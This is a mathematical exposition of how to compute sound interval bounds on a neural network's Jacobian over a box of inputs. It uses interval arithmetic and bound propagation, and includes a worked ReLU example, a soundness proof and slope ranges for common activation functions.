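# Interval bounds on a neural network's input gradient over a set of inputs

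## Jacobians, input sets and interval arithmetic

Interval bounds on a neural network's input gradient give a lower and an upper bound on the derivative of each output with respect to each input. The bounds hold at every point in a chosen set of inputs, but they are usually wider than the derivative's true range. Ordinary automatic differentiation, which computes gradients during training, gives the exact derivative at only one point.

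Researchers use such bounds to certify that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's prediction and to limit how fast a network's output can change within a region. They also use them to constrain a network's explanations during training and to prove that a physical system's trajectories converge toward one another under a neural controller.

### The network and its Jacobian

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Write $x$ for the vector of inputs and set $a_0 = x$. Each hidden layer $l = 1, \dots, H-1$ then computes

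$$z_l = W_l\, a_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad a_l = \sigma(z_l),$$

and the last layer returns $y = W_H\, a_{H-1} + b_H$. The matrix $W_l$ holds the layer's weights and the vector $b_l$ its biases. The entries of $z_l$ are the pre-activations, one weighted sum plus bias for each neuron. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of methods that prove properties of networks, use nearly the same set-up. They assume that every activation is nondecreasing, and they put one on the output layer as well; if that one is the identity, the two definitions agree.

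The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, with one row for each output and one column for each input. For a network with a single output it has one row, the input gradient. The chain rule gives it layer by layer. A small change $\delta$ in $a_{l-1}$ changes the pre-activations by $W_l\,\delta$, and the activation function then multiplies each neuron's change by its slope, the derivative $\sigma'$ at that neuron's current pre-activation. With the slopes of layer $l$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D_l$,

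$$J(x) = W_H\, D_{H-1}(x)\, W_{H-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1 .$$

Once training has ended, the weights are constants. The biases do not appear in the product at all, though they shift the pre-activations and so affect the slopes. Only the matrices $D_l$ change from one input to the next, so all the uncertainty about $J$ over a set of inputs comes from the slopes. With one hidden layer this is easy to see entry by entry:

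$$J_{ij}(x) = \sum_k (W_2)_{ik}\, s_k(x)\, (W_1)_{kj},$$

a sum of the slopes $s_k$ with known coefficients.

In a ReLU network every slope is 0 or 1, so with $n$ hidden neurons there are up to $2^n$ patterns of slopes to list, and it is hard to determine which of them occur in a given region. Liu and colleagues note that the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer and the number of layers, which makes exact methods require a lot of computation.

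### Why samples give no guarantee

The input set throughout is a box, a product of intervals with one interval for each input coordinate. One way to study the gradient over a box is to compute it at many points and look at the largest and smallest values. This can miss what matters, even for a tiny network. Take one input $x$ in $[0,1]$, two hidden ReLU neurons and the output

$$f(x) = 1000\,\max(0,\, x - 0.503) \;-\; 1000\,\max(0,\, x - 0.504).$$

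The output is 0 up to $x = 0.503$, climbs to 1 by $x = 0.504$, and stays there. Its gradient is 1000 on a stretch of length 0.001 and zero on both sides. The gradient is zero at all 101 points of an evenly spaced grid, and a thousand points drawn uniformly at random all miss the ramp with a probability of about 37%. More points help here because there is only one input, but with hundreds of inputs no practical sample comes close to filling the box. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason for verification, since the input space is effectively infinite and nobody can check it point by point.

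What one wants in place of a sample is a pair of matrices $L$ and $U$ with

$$L_{ij} \le J_{ij}(x) \le U_{ij} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the input set.}$$

Such a bound is sound, meaning that no input in the set can violate it. A sound bound can still be loose, so $-\infty$ and $+\infty$ are sound bounds but useless ones. Liu and colleagues similarly call a verification program sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. A sound method may still fail to prove a true property. If the bounds on an entry of $J$ include zero, we cannot tell from them alone whether the derivative changes sign somewhere in the box or the bounds are just loose.

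Entrywise bounds on the Jacobian also control the outputs themselves. A straight line between two points $x$ and $x'$ of a box stays inside the box, so adding up the derivative along that line gives

$$f_i(x') - f_i(x) \;\in\; \sum_j\, [L_{ij}, U_{ij}]\,(x'_j - x_j).$$

Interval bounds on the Jacobian over a box of inputs limit how much any output can change between any two inputs in the box. If the lower bound $L_{ij}$ on the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ is at least zero, raising input $j$ never lowers output $i$ anywhere in the box. This holds even though ReLU has no derivative at zero, because the function is continuous and the bounds cover the slopes on both sides of the kink.

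### Arithmetic with intervals

$L$ and $U$ are computed with interval arithmetic. Ramon Moore conceived it in the spring of 1958, according to his own account, which Hansen (2001) records in *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore*. Moore followed it with a report on computer implementation by January 1959, a Stanford dissertation in 1962 and the book *Interval Analysis* in 1966. He was concerned with rounding error. In the dissertation's preface, quoted by Muller, Brunie and colleagues (2018) in *Interval Arithmetic*, he observes that a computer does in an hour what would take a person with a desk calculator five years, and that anyone planning five years of such work would worry about how far the errors accumulate.

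Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, treats an interval as a kind of number made up of two real numbers, and derives its arithmetic from elementary facts about inequalities. Addition works endpoint by endpoint:

$$[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c,\; b + d].$$

Multiplication by a constant depends on the sign of the constant. A positive $p$ keeps the endpoints in order, $p\,[a,b] = [pa, pb]$, and a negative $n$ swaps them, $n\,[a,b] = [nb, na]$, so that $-2\,[1,3] = [-6,-2]$. Subtraction is addition of the negative, which gives $[a,b] - [c,d] = [a-d,\; b-c]$. For a product of two intervals,

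$$[a,b]\,[c,d] = [\min(ac, ad, bc, bd),\; \max(ac, ad, bc, bd)].$$

Four endpoint products are enough to multiply two intervals because $xy$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur at corners of the box formed by the two intervals. For example, the endpoint products of $[-1,2]$ and $[3,4]$ are $-3$, $-4$, $6$ and $8$, so $[-1,2]\,[3,4] = [-4,8]$.

Any calculation built from these operations returns an interval that contains the exact result for every choice of numbers from the starting intervals. Moore states that a computer program must also round lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so that the computed interval still contains the correct one. Network verification software does not always do this, and a bound that is sound in exact arithmetic can then fail by a rounding error. Liu and colleagues leave floating-point behaviour outside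 the scope of their survey.

One of Moore's examples can be written as a network. The integrals $I_n = \frac{1}{e}\int_0^1 x^n e^x\,dx$ satisfy $I_n = 1 - n\,I_{n-1}$, so each can be computed from the one before, starting with $I_0 \approx 0.632$. Starting from the two-digit value 0.63, seven steps give $I_7 = 10.8$, but the correct value is about 0.112. Starting from the interval $[0.63, 0.64]$, the same steps in interval arithmetic give $[-39.6, 10.8]$, which contains the correct value and shows that two digits were too few. In this report's notation, the recurrence is a seven-layer network with one neuron in each layer, weights $-1, -2, \dots, -7$, every bias equal to 1 and no activation function. Its Jacobian is the product of the weights, $-5040$, and 5040 times the starting width of 0.01 is 50.4, exactly the width of the final interval. Interval arithmetic therefore adds no overestimate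 here, and the final interval is wide only because the calculation is so sensitive to its input.

### Dependency loss

Other intervals are wide for no good reason. The expression $x - x$ is zero for every $x$. Interval arithmetic on $x \in [0,1]$ gives

$$[0,1] - [0,1] = [0 - 1,\; 1 - 0] = [-1, 1],$$

because the subtraction rule allows the first $x$ to be 0 while the second is 1. *Breakthrough in Interval Data Fitting I. The Role of Hausdorff Distance* (2009) gives the example in the general form $[0,a] - [0,a] = [-a,a]$ and warns that such overestimation is almost certain whenever a variable appears more than once. The usual name is the dependency problem. The looseness itself is dependency loss: the result is still sound, but it covers combinations of values that cannot occur together.

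Kearfott's *Interval Computations* gives the example $f(x) = x(x-1)$ on $[0,1]$. Direct evaluation gives $[0,1]\,[-1,0] = [-1,0]$, while the exact range is $[-\tfrac14, 0]$. Each operation is exact on its own, but combining them widens the result. Writing the function as $(x - \tfrac12)^2 - \tfrac14$ avoids this because $x$ appears only once. The square lies in $[0, \tfrac14]$, so the result is exactly $[-\tfrac14, 0]$. By a theorem from Moore's 1966 book, restated in *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020), interval arithmetic gives the exact range of any continuous function whose expression contains each variable at most once.

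A trained network generally can't be rewritten this way, because each input coordinate feeds every neuron in the first layer, and each of those neurons feeds every neuron in the second. Interval analysis has other remedies, several of them relevant to networks. One is to split the input intervals into narrower ones, which reduces the overestimation. Cutting $[0,1]$ into ten equal pieces and evaluating $x - x$ on each gives $[-0.1, 0.1]$ overall. Moore reports that subdivision can make the bounds on a rational function arbitrarily tight, though the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (2022) lists affine arithmetic and Taylor models among the alternatives. Both keep a formula for how each quantity depends on the inputs, while plain interval arithmetic keeps only two endpoints.

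Derivative bounds can also reduce overestimation. In Kearfott's example the derivative $2x - 1$ lies in $[-1,1]$, so the function lies within $f(0.5) + [-1,1]\,[-0.5,0.5] = [-0.75, 0.25]$. The direct result $[-1,0]$ is also sound, so the function must lie in the overlap $[-0.75, 0]$, which is tighter than either interval. The gain is larger if the derivative bounds show that a function is monotonic in some variable, since the extremes must then lie at that variable's endpoints and its repeated occurrences no longer cause overestimation. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* rates detecting such monotonicity as the most powerful method against overestimation.

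### Interval bound propagation

Applied to the values of neurons, this arithmetic is interval bound propagation (IBP). It pushes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose that the values entering layer $l$ lie between the vectors $\underline{a}_{l-1}$ and $\overline{a}_{l-1}$; for the first layer these are the corners of the input box. A neuron's weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight takes its lower bound and every input with a negative weight takes its upper bound. So split the weight matrix into $W_l^+$, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and $W_l^-$, which keeps the negative ones. Then

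$$\underline{z}_l = W_l^+\, \underline{a}_{l-1} + W_l^-\, \overline{a}_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad \overline{z}_l = W_l^+\, \overline{a}_{l-1} + W_l^-\, \underline{a}_{l-1} + b_l .$$

A nondecreasing activation function preserves order, so the layer's output bounds are $\underline{a}_l = \sigma(\underline{z}_l)$ and $\overline{a}_l = \sigma(\overline{z}_l)$. For example, if a neuron has pre-activation $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$ and both inputs are in $[0,1]$, the pre-activation's lower bound is $-3 + 1 = -2$ and its upper bound is $2 + 1 = 3$. After ReLU, the neuron's output lies in $[0,3]$.

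The first layer's bounds are exact for each neuron taken alone, since each input occurs once in its sum. Dependency loss begins at the second layer. The formulas multiply the vector of interval widths by the absolute values of the weights, so the widths of two large terms of opposite sign add up, even though the terms themselves would cancel at any actual input. In the ramp from earlier, the hidden neurons lie in $[0, 0.497]$ and $[0, 0.496]$, and IBP bounds the output by $[-496, 497]$, while the true range is $[0,1]$. The bounds also lose precision because the values of a layer, taken together, rarely fill a box. For example, a square turned by 45 degrees fills only half of the smallest upright box around it. Kearfott describes this wrapping effect for differential equations solved in time steps, where the overestimation grows exponentially from step to step if the algorithm doesn't account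 for it. A network's layers compose in the same way, so deep networks probably suffer from it too.

Bounds on the Jacobian always need these pre-activation bounds first. The slope of a neuron depends on its pre-activation, and without limits on the pre-activation there is no telling which slopes can occur. With them, each neuron gets a slope interval, a lower and an upper bound on $\sigma'$ over $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$. A ReLU neuron with $\underline{z} \ge 0$ is active and has slope 1; one with $\overline{z} \le 0$ is inactive and has slope 0; one with $\underline{z} < 0 < \overline{z}$ is unstable, and its slope interval is $[0,1]$. Both hidden neurons of the ramp are unstable on $[0,1]$, so its gradient lies in

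$$1000\,[0,1] - 1000\,[0,1] = [-1000, 1000].$$

The upper bound is exact and accounts for the steep stretch that the grid of 101 points missed. The lower bound is sound but very loose. A gradient of $-1000$ would require the second neuron to have slope 1 while the first has slope 0, which never happens because the second switches on only after the first.

Loose pre-activation bounds also loosen the bounds on the Jacobian. Suppose two hidden neurons both equal $x$ on $[0,1]$, and a neuron in the next layer computes the first minus the second plus 0.5. Its pre-activation is 0.5 at every input, so it is always active and its slope is always 1. IBP bounds the pre-activation by $[-0.5, 1.5]$, so the neuron counts as unstable and its slope enters the Jacobian calculation as $[0,1]$. Liu and colleagues describe several tighter ways to bound pre-activations, including solving a linear program for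 each neuron. Any of them can replace IBP, because the rules for bounding the Jacobian use only the slope intervals.

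## The forward rule for monotone activations, worked on a small network

Once every neuron has a slope interval, one more pass through the network bounds the Jacobian. The forward rule makes this pass in the same direction as IBP. It bounds the derivatives of layer 1 with respect to the input, uses those bounds to bound the derivatives of layer 2, and so on up to the output. The recursion below comes from the survey by Liu and colleagues.

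### The recursion

Let $G_l(x)$ hold the derivatives of the outputs $a_l$ of layer $l$ with respect to the inputs, with one row for each neuron and one column for each input coordinate. Let $\hat G_l(x)$ hold the derivatives of the pre-activations $z_l$ in the same arrangement. Each input has derivative 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to the others, so $G_0$ is the identity matrix $I$. From there the chain rule alternates between two steps,

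$$\hat G_l = W_l\, G_{l-1}, \qquad G_l = D_l\, \hat G_l .$$

The output layer has no activation function, so $J = \hat G_H$. At a single input, all of these matrices are known and the recursion gives the exact Jacobian. Over a box, $G_{l-1}$ and $D_l$ vary with $x$, so the forward rule propagates a lower and an upper bound on every entry.

For the multiplication by $W_l$, the IBP formulas apply without the bias, with each column of $G_{l-1}$ in place of the neuron values:

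$$\underline{\hat G}_l = W_l^+\, \underline G_{l-1} + W_l^-\, \overline G_{l-1}, \qquad \overline{\hat G}_l = W_l^+\, \overline G_{l-1} + W_l^-\, \underline G_{l-1}.$$

According to NeuralVerification's *Helper Functions*, the function `interval_map` in the software that accompanies the survey does this step and accepts both vectors and matrices. Column $j$ describes how a small change in input $j$ affects each neuron, and each column is computed independently of the others. Someone who needs only the derivative with respect to one input can therefore start from that column of the identity matrix and skip the rest.

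The other step multiplies each row of $\hat G_l$ by the slope of its neuron. Here both factors are intervals.

### Why nonnegative slopes make the extremes easy

Multiplying two intervals generally requires computing four endpoint products. Suppose a neuron's activation function has slope $s$ in $[\underline s, \overline s]$, and its pre-activation has derivative $g$ in $[\underline g, \overline g]$ with respect to some input. The activation functions are nondecreasing, so $\underline s \ge 0$.

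Multiplying an inequality by a nonnegative number preserves it. Whatever the slope turns out to be, $s\,g \ge s\,\underline g$, so the minimum of the product always uses the lower bound of the incoming derivative, and $\overline g$ plays no part in it. It remains to choose the slope that makes $s\,\underline g$ smallest. If $\underline g$ is positive, that is the smallest slope. If $\underline g$ is negative, it is the largest slope, since a larger multiple of a negative number is further below zero. The maximum works the same way with $\overline g$:

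$$\min s\,g = \begin{cases} \underline s\,\underline g & \text{if } \underline g \ge 0,\\ \overline s\,\underline g & \text{if } \underline g < 0, \end{cases} \qquad \max s\,g = \begin{cases} \overline s\,\overline g & \text{if } \overline g \ge 0,\\ \underline s\,\overline g & \text{if } \overline g < 0. \end{cases}$$

Each end of the result requires one sign check and one multiplication, so the step takes two products instead of four. With a slope in $[0.2, 0.9]$, an incoming derivative in $[1,2]$ gives $[0.2, 1.8]$, and one in $[-3,2]$ gives $[-2.7, 1.8]$. The bounds from this step are exact if the slope and the incoming derivative can vary independently, because some pair of values attains each end.

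For a whole layer, put the lower ends of the slope intervals on the diagonal of $\underline D_l$ and the upper ends on the diagonal of $\overline D_l$. Writing $M^+$ and $M^-$ for the positive and the negative entries of a matrix $M$, as with the weights,

$$\underline G_l = \underline D_l\, \underline{\hat G}_l^{\,+} + \overline D_l\, \underline{\hat G}_l^{\,-}, \qquad \overline G_l = \overline D_l\, \overline{\hat G}_l^{\,+} + \underline D_l\, \overline{\hat G}_l^{\,-}.$$

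In each entry at least one of the two terms is zero, so the formula only picks the right slope.

The shortcut fails if a slope can be negative. Suppose the slope lies in $[-0.1, 1]$ and the incoming derivative in $[1,2]$. The smallest product is $-0.1 \times 2 = -0.2$, which uses the derivative's upper bound. The shortcut uses the lower bound instead and returns $-0.1 \times 1 = -0.1$, which is unsound. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), which also bounds input gradients with interval arithmetic, computes all four products of endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest. This also works for negative slopes, and for nonnegative ones it gives the same bounds as the shortcut with more multiplications.

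### ReLU networks and the algorithm

With ReLU the multiplications by slopes disappear. An active neuron passes its row of derivative bounds on unchanged, and an inactive neuron replaces it with zeros. For an unstable neuron, with slope interval $[0,1]$, the formulas reduce to

$$[\min(\underline g, 0),\; \max(\overline g, 0)],$$

so the neuron stretches each interval just far enough to include zero. An incoming $[1,2]$ becomes $[0,2]$, while $[-1,2]$ stays as it is.

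All looseness in a ReLU network's Jacobian bounds therefore starts at unstable neurons. If no neuron is unstable over the box, every interval in the recursion is a single number and the forward rule returns the exact Jacobian, which is constant over the box. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) makes a similar observation about the backward direction. Where the sign of a neuron's pre-activation is known, the backward step is linear in the incoming derivative and needs no approximation. The step multiplies two varying quantities only at the other neurons.

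The whole method takes a few lines of code. `W⁺` and `W⁻` are the weights of layer `l` split by sign, and `s_lo` and `s_hi` are the lower and upper ends of its slope intervals, which multiply row by row. Each assignment computes both right-hand sides before overwriting any variable.

```
L, U = I, I
for l = 1 to H:
    L, U = W⁺ L + W⁻ U,   W⁺ U + W⁻ L
    if l < H:
        L, U = s_lo max(L,0) + s_hi min(L,0),
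               s_hi max(U,0) + s_lo min(U,0)
return L, U
```

Each layer takes four matrix products, while the exact derivative at one input takes one. The recursion works for any nondecreasing activation function with known slope intervals, though finding these intervals takes a little more work for sigmoid and tanh. The survey's software, NeuralVerification, computes slope bounds only for ReLU. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) builds Fast-Lip on the ReLU form of this recursion, using pre-activation bounds from a linear relaxation instead of IBP.

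### Soundness

The bounds $\underline G_l \le G_l(x) \le \overline G_l$ hold in every entry, for every layer $l$ and every $x$ in the box. The proof is by induction on the layer.

For $l = 0$, both bounds equal $I$, and so does $G_0$. Suppose the claim holds for layer $l-1$, and let $x$ be any point in the box. Let $w_{ik}$ be the entries of $W_l$ and $g_{kj}(x)$ those of $G_{l-1}(x)$. Entry $(i,j)$ of $\hat G_l(x)$ is the sum of $w_{ik}\,g_{kj}(x)$ over $k$. Each term is at least $w_{ik}\,\underline g_{kj}$ if $w_{ik} \ge 0$, and at least $w_{ik}\,\overline g_{kj}$ if $w_{ik} < 0$. Summing these lower bounds over $k$ gives entry $(i,j)$ of $\underline{\hat G}_l$, so the lower bound holds. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives the upper bound.

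For the scaling step, let $\hat g(x)$ be an entry of $\hat G_l(x)$ in the row of a neuron with slope $s(x)$. The slope is nonnegative and lies in its interval, so

$$s(x)\,\hat g(x) \;\ge\; s(x)\,\underline{\hat g} \;\ge\; \min(\underline s\,\underline{\hat g},\; \overline s\,\underline{\hat g}),$$

and the right-hand side is the entry of $\underline G_l$. The upper bound again follows by reversing the inequalities. This proves the claim for layer $l$, and the multiplication by $W_H$ carries it to the Jacobian.

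The induction uses only two facts about the slopes: they are nonnegative, and their intervals are sound.

*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) proves the corresponding result for what it calls tail networks, the part of a network from some layer up to the output. Its proof shows that the interval computation is inclusion isotonic, meaning that shrinking the input intervals always gives results contained in the original ones. By the Fundamental Theorem of Interval Analysis, the result then encloses the true Jacobians. The forward rule with IBP is also inclusion isotonic, so shrinking the box never widens the bounds.

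### The small network

The example has two inputs, two hidden ReLU layers with two neurons each, and one linear output:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},\; b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},\; b_3 = 5 .$$

The input set is the box $[-1,1] \times [-1,1]$. The first step is to bound the pre-activations with IBP. In layer 1 they are $x_1 + x_2$, which lies in $[-2,2]$, and $x_1 - x_2 + 3$, which lies in $[1,5]$. After ReLU, the two neurons lie in $[0,2]$ and $[1,5]$. In layer 2, the first pre-activation is the first neuron minus the second, plus 1, so IBP bounds it by $[0 - 5 + 1,\; 2 - 1 + 1] = [-4, 2]$. The second pre-activation is the sum of the two neurons, which lies in $[1,7]$. The first neuron of each hidden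 layer is therefore unstable, with slope interval $[0,1]$, and the second is active, with slope 1.

The forward rule starts from the identity matrix, so $\hat G_1 = W_1$ exactly. The unstable neuron stretches both entries of its row to include zero:

$$G_1 \in \begin{pmatrix} [0,1] & [0,1]\\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $W_2$ takes the difference of the two rows for the first neuron and their sum for the second:

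$$\hat G_2 \in \begin{pmatrix} [0,1] - 1 & [0,1] + 1\\ [0,1] + 1 & [0,1] - 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} [-1,0] & [1,2]\\ [1,2] & [-1,0] \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first row the slope interval $[0,1]$ leaves $[-1,0]$ alone, since it already includes zero, and stretches $[1,2]$ to $[0,2]$. The second row passes through unchanged. The output weights then subtract the second row from the first,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} \in [-1,0] - [1,2] = [-3,-1], \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2} \in [0,2] - [-1,0] = [0,3].$$

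These bounds are loose, but they show that neither partial derivative changes sign over the box. Raising $x_1$ always lowers the output, and raising $x_2$ never lowers it. The output is therefore smallest at the corner $(1,-1)$ and largest at $(-1,1)$. The network outputs 0 and 4 at those corners, so its exact range over the box is $[0,4]$. IBP alone bounds the output by $[-2,6]$.

### The true Jacobian and the two causes of looseness

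The network is small enough to write its Jacobian out. Let $a$ be the slope of the first neuron in layer 1 and $b$ the slope of the first neuron in layer 2. The other two slopes are 1, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} = b(a-1) - (a+1) = ab - a - b - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2} = b(a+1) - (a-1) = ab + b - a + 1 .$$

If $a$ and $b$ could vary independently over $[0,1]$, the extremes would lie at corners of the unit square, because both expressions are linear in each variable when the other is fixed. The four corners give $-1$, $-2$, $-2$ and $-2$ for the first derivative and 1, 0, 2 and 2 for the second. The table compares the resulting ranges with the forward rule's bounds and with the values that actually occur.

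| | $\partial y/\partial x_1$ | $\partial y/\partial x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward rule with IBP | $[-3,-1]$ | $[0,3]$ |
| Slopes $a$ and $b$ free in $[0,1]$ | $[-2,-1]$ | $[0,2]$ |
| Values that occur in the box | $-2$ or $-1$ | $0$ or $1$ |

The difference between the first and second rows of the table is dependency loss. The slope $a$ affects the output through both neurons of layer 2, and the forward rule bounds each route separately. The lower bound of $-3$ combines the minimum of $b(a-1)$, which is $-1$ and requires $a = 0$, with the maximum of $a+1$, which is $2$ and requires $a = 1$, so the same neuron would have to be off and on at once. The upper bound of $3$ on the other derivative mixes $a = 1$ and $a = 0$ in the same way.

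Factoring removes this loss. The two derivatives equal $(1-a)(1-b) - 2$ and $2 - (1+a)(1-b)$. Each slope occurs only once in each expression, so interval arithmetic gives their exact ranges, $[-2,-1]$ and $[0,2]$.

With many neurons there is usually no such factored form. The Jacobian is still linear in each slope separately, so its extremes over free slopes lie at corners, but $u$ unstable neurons give $2^u$ corners to check. In *RecurJac*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) pose the same problem as an optimization over the slopes within their intervals. Finding the exact extremes would take exponential time, so they compute sound bounds in polynomial time instead. They also warn that deriving each layer's bounds only from the neighbouring layer's bounds, as the forward rule does, gives very loose results.

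What separates the second row of the table from the third is a loose pre-activation bound. IBP allows the first neuron of layer 2 to reach a pre-activation of 2, but that neuron never switches on. Where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, its pre-activation is

$$(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2 + 3) + 1 = 2x_2 - 2 \le 0 .$$

Where $x_1 + x_2 < 0$, the first term is zero, leaving $x_2 - x_1 - 2$, which is also at most 0. IBP gets an upper bound of 2 because it combines the largest value of one neuron in layer 1 with the smallest value of the other. The first neuron reaches 2 only at the corner $(1,1)$, where the second equals 3. The second falls to 1 only at $(-1,1)$, where the first equals 0.

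The slope $b$ is therefore 0 throughout the box, and the derivatives reduce to $-1-a$ and $1-a$. They equal $-2$ and 0 where $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, and $-1$ and 1 where it is negative. On the edge $x_2 = 1$, the pre-activation is zero, where ReLU has no derivative. The neuron would switch on just beyond that edge, outside the box, so slope 0 is correct for every move within the box.

The two causes interact in this network, because tighter pre-activation bounds can remove both. If the forward rule received the correct slope interval for $b$, the single value 0, the term that contains the repeated $a$ would vanish, and the rule would return $[-2,-1]$ and $[0,1]$ without any factoring. Fixing either cause alone raises the lower bound of $-3$ to $-2$. Factoring alone lowers the upper bound on the other derivative from 3 to 2, while the correct slope alone lowers it to 1.

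That effort can still fall short. A linear relaxation of the kind that Weng and colleagues use replaces an unstable ReLU on $[\underline z, \overline z]$ with the straight line from $(\underline z, 0)$ to $(\overline z, \overline z)$ when it needs an upper bound. For the first neuron of layer 1 this line is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2) + 1$. The first pre-activation of layer 2 is then at most

$$\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1 - (x_1 - x_2 + 3) + 1 = -\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac32 x_2 - 1,$$

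which is at most 1 on the box. This improves on IBP's 2, but the neuron still counts as unstable and the bounds on the Jacobian do not change at all. For ReLU only the sign of a pre-activation bound matters, so a tighter bound helps only once it crosses zero. The proof that the neuron stays off had to treat the two signs of $x_1 + x_2$ separately.

### One hidden layer

With a single hidden layer, dependency loss of this kind cannot occur. Each entry of the Jacobian is then the sum $\sum_k c_k\, s_k$ from the previous section, with $c_k = (W_2)_{ik}\,(W_1)_{kj}$, and every slope $s_k$ occurs in it exactly once. The smallest value that free slopes allow takes the low end of the slope interval wherever $c_k$ is positive and the high end wherever it is negative:

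$$L_{ij} = \sum_{c_k > 0} c_k\, \underline s_k + \sum_{c_k < 0} c_k\, \overline s_k .$$

Swapping $\underline s_k$ and $\overline s_k$ gives the upper bound. Zhang and colleagues use the same two formulas for the last hidden layer of a deeper network, where their recursion starts. The forward rule gives the same bounds. It multiplies each first-layer weight by its slope interval, which is exact, and then adds terms that share no slope.

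Moore's theorem on expressions that use each variable once covers this case. According to Walster (2001), in *Moore’s Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*, the theorem also requires that the expression be rational, that its values be real, and that no division by zero occur. A sum of slopes with constant coefficients meets all these conditions. For expressions in general, Lorkowski, Kosheleva and Kreinovich point out that computing the exact range over given intervals is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is likely to exist.

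In the small network, each second-layer pre-activation is the output of a network with one hidden layer, so the bounds on $\hat G_2$ are exact. For instance, the first row has entries $a-1$ and $a+1$, and the forward rule gives $[-1,0]$ and $[1,2]$. The bounds become loose only in the last step, when the output weights combine two rows that both contain $a$.

Bounds that are exact for free slopes can also be loose over the inputs. The ramp in the previous section has one hidden layer and exact pre-activation bounds. Its gradient bounds of $[-1000,1000]$ are exact for free slopes, but the true gradient is never negative. The bounds are loose because the slope intervals don't record which slopes can occur together, not because of a repeated slope or a loose pre-activation bound.

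The formulas also bound each entry of the gradient separately, using the worst slopes for that entry. Those slopes may not be the worst for another entry, so the ranges taken together can allow gradients that never occur. In the small network the gradient is either $(-2,0)$ or $(-1,1)$, so its absolute values always add up to 2, but the exact ranges of the two entries, $[-2,-1]$ and $[0,1]$, would allow a sum of 3. Finding the true maximum of this sum is hard even with one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues report that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proved in 2018 that for ReLU networks it is equivalent to Max-Cut, the NP-complete problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

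## Derivative ranges for common activation functions

The forward rule takes a slope interval for each neuron as input. For ReLU, the signs of the pre-activation bounds determine this interval. Most other activation functions have slopes that vary continuously, so the interval must run from the smallest to the largest value of $\sigma'$ between $\underline z$ and $\overline z$. Computing the slope only at $\underline z$ and $\overline z$ is enough for some activation functions but can give unsound bounds for others, including sigmoid.

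### Monotone values and monotone slopes

A nondecreasing activation function maps the ends of the pre-activation interval to the ends of the neuron's value interval, as IBP requires. Its slopes are also nonnegative, so the forward rule needs only two products. However, the slope is not necessarily smallest at one end of the interval and largest at the other. That is guaranteed only if the slope itself is monotone, as it is for a convex function, whose slope never decreases.

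A function can be nondecreasing without being convex, and vice versa. Sigmoid is nondecreasing but not convex. The square $z^2$ is convex with slope $2z$, so on $[-1,2]$ the slopes at the endpoints give the correct slope interval $[-2,4]$. But $z^2$ is not nondecreasing on that interval, so its endpoint values, 1 and 4, miss the minimum of 0.

In general, the slope's minimum and maximum over an interval each lie at an endpoint or at an interior point where the slope switches between rising and falling. We therefore only need to know where each function's slope makes this switch. In the table, $S(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution.

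| Activation | Slope | Slope turns at | Slope range over all $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 or 1 | nowhere | 0 to 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | $\alpha$ or 1 | nowhere | $\alpha$ to 1 |
| Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$ | $S(z)$ | nowhere | 0 to 1 |
| Sigmoid, $S(z)$ | $S(z)(1-S(z))$ | 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Tanh | $1-\tanh^2 z$ | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Arctan | $1/(1+z^2)$ | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| SiLU, $z\,S(z)$ | $S(z)\,(1+z(1-S(z)))$ | about $\pm 2.4$ | about $-0.1$ to 1.1 |
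| GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$ | $\Phi(z)+z\varphi(z)$ | $\pm\sqrt2$ | about $-0.129$ to 1.129 |

### Convex activations

For a convex activation function the slope interval is simply $[\sigma'(\underline z), \sigma'(\overline z)]$. Some proofs about neural controllers also rely on convexity.

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and its slope is the sigmoid. On $[-1,2]$ its slope interval is $[S(-1), S(2)] = [0.269, 0.881]$.

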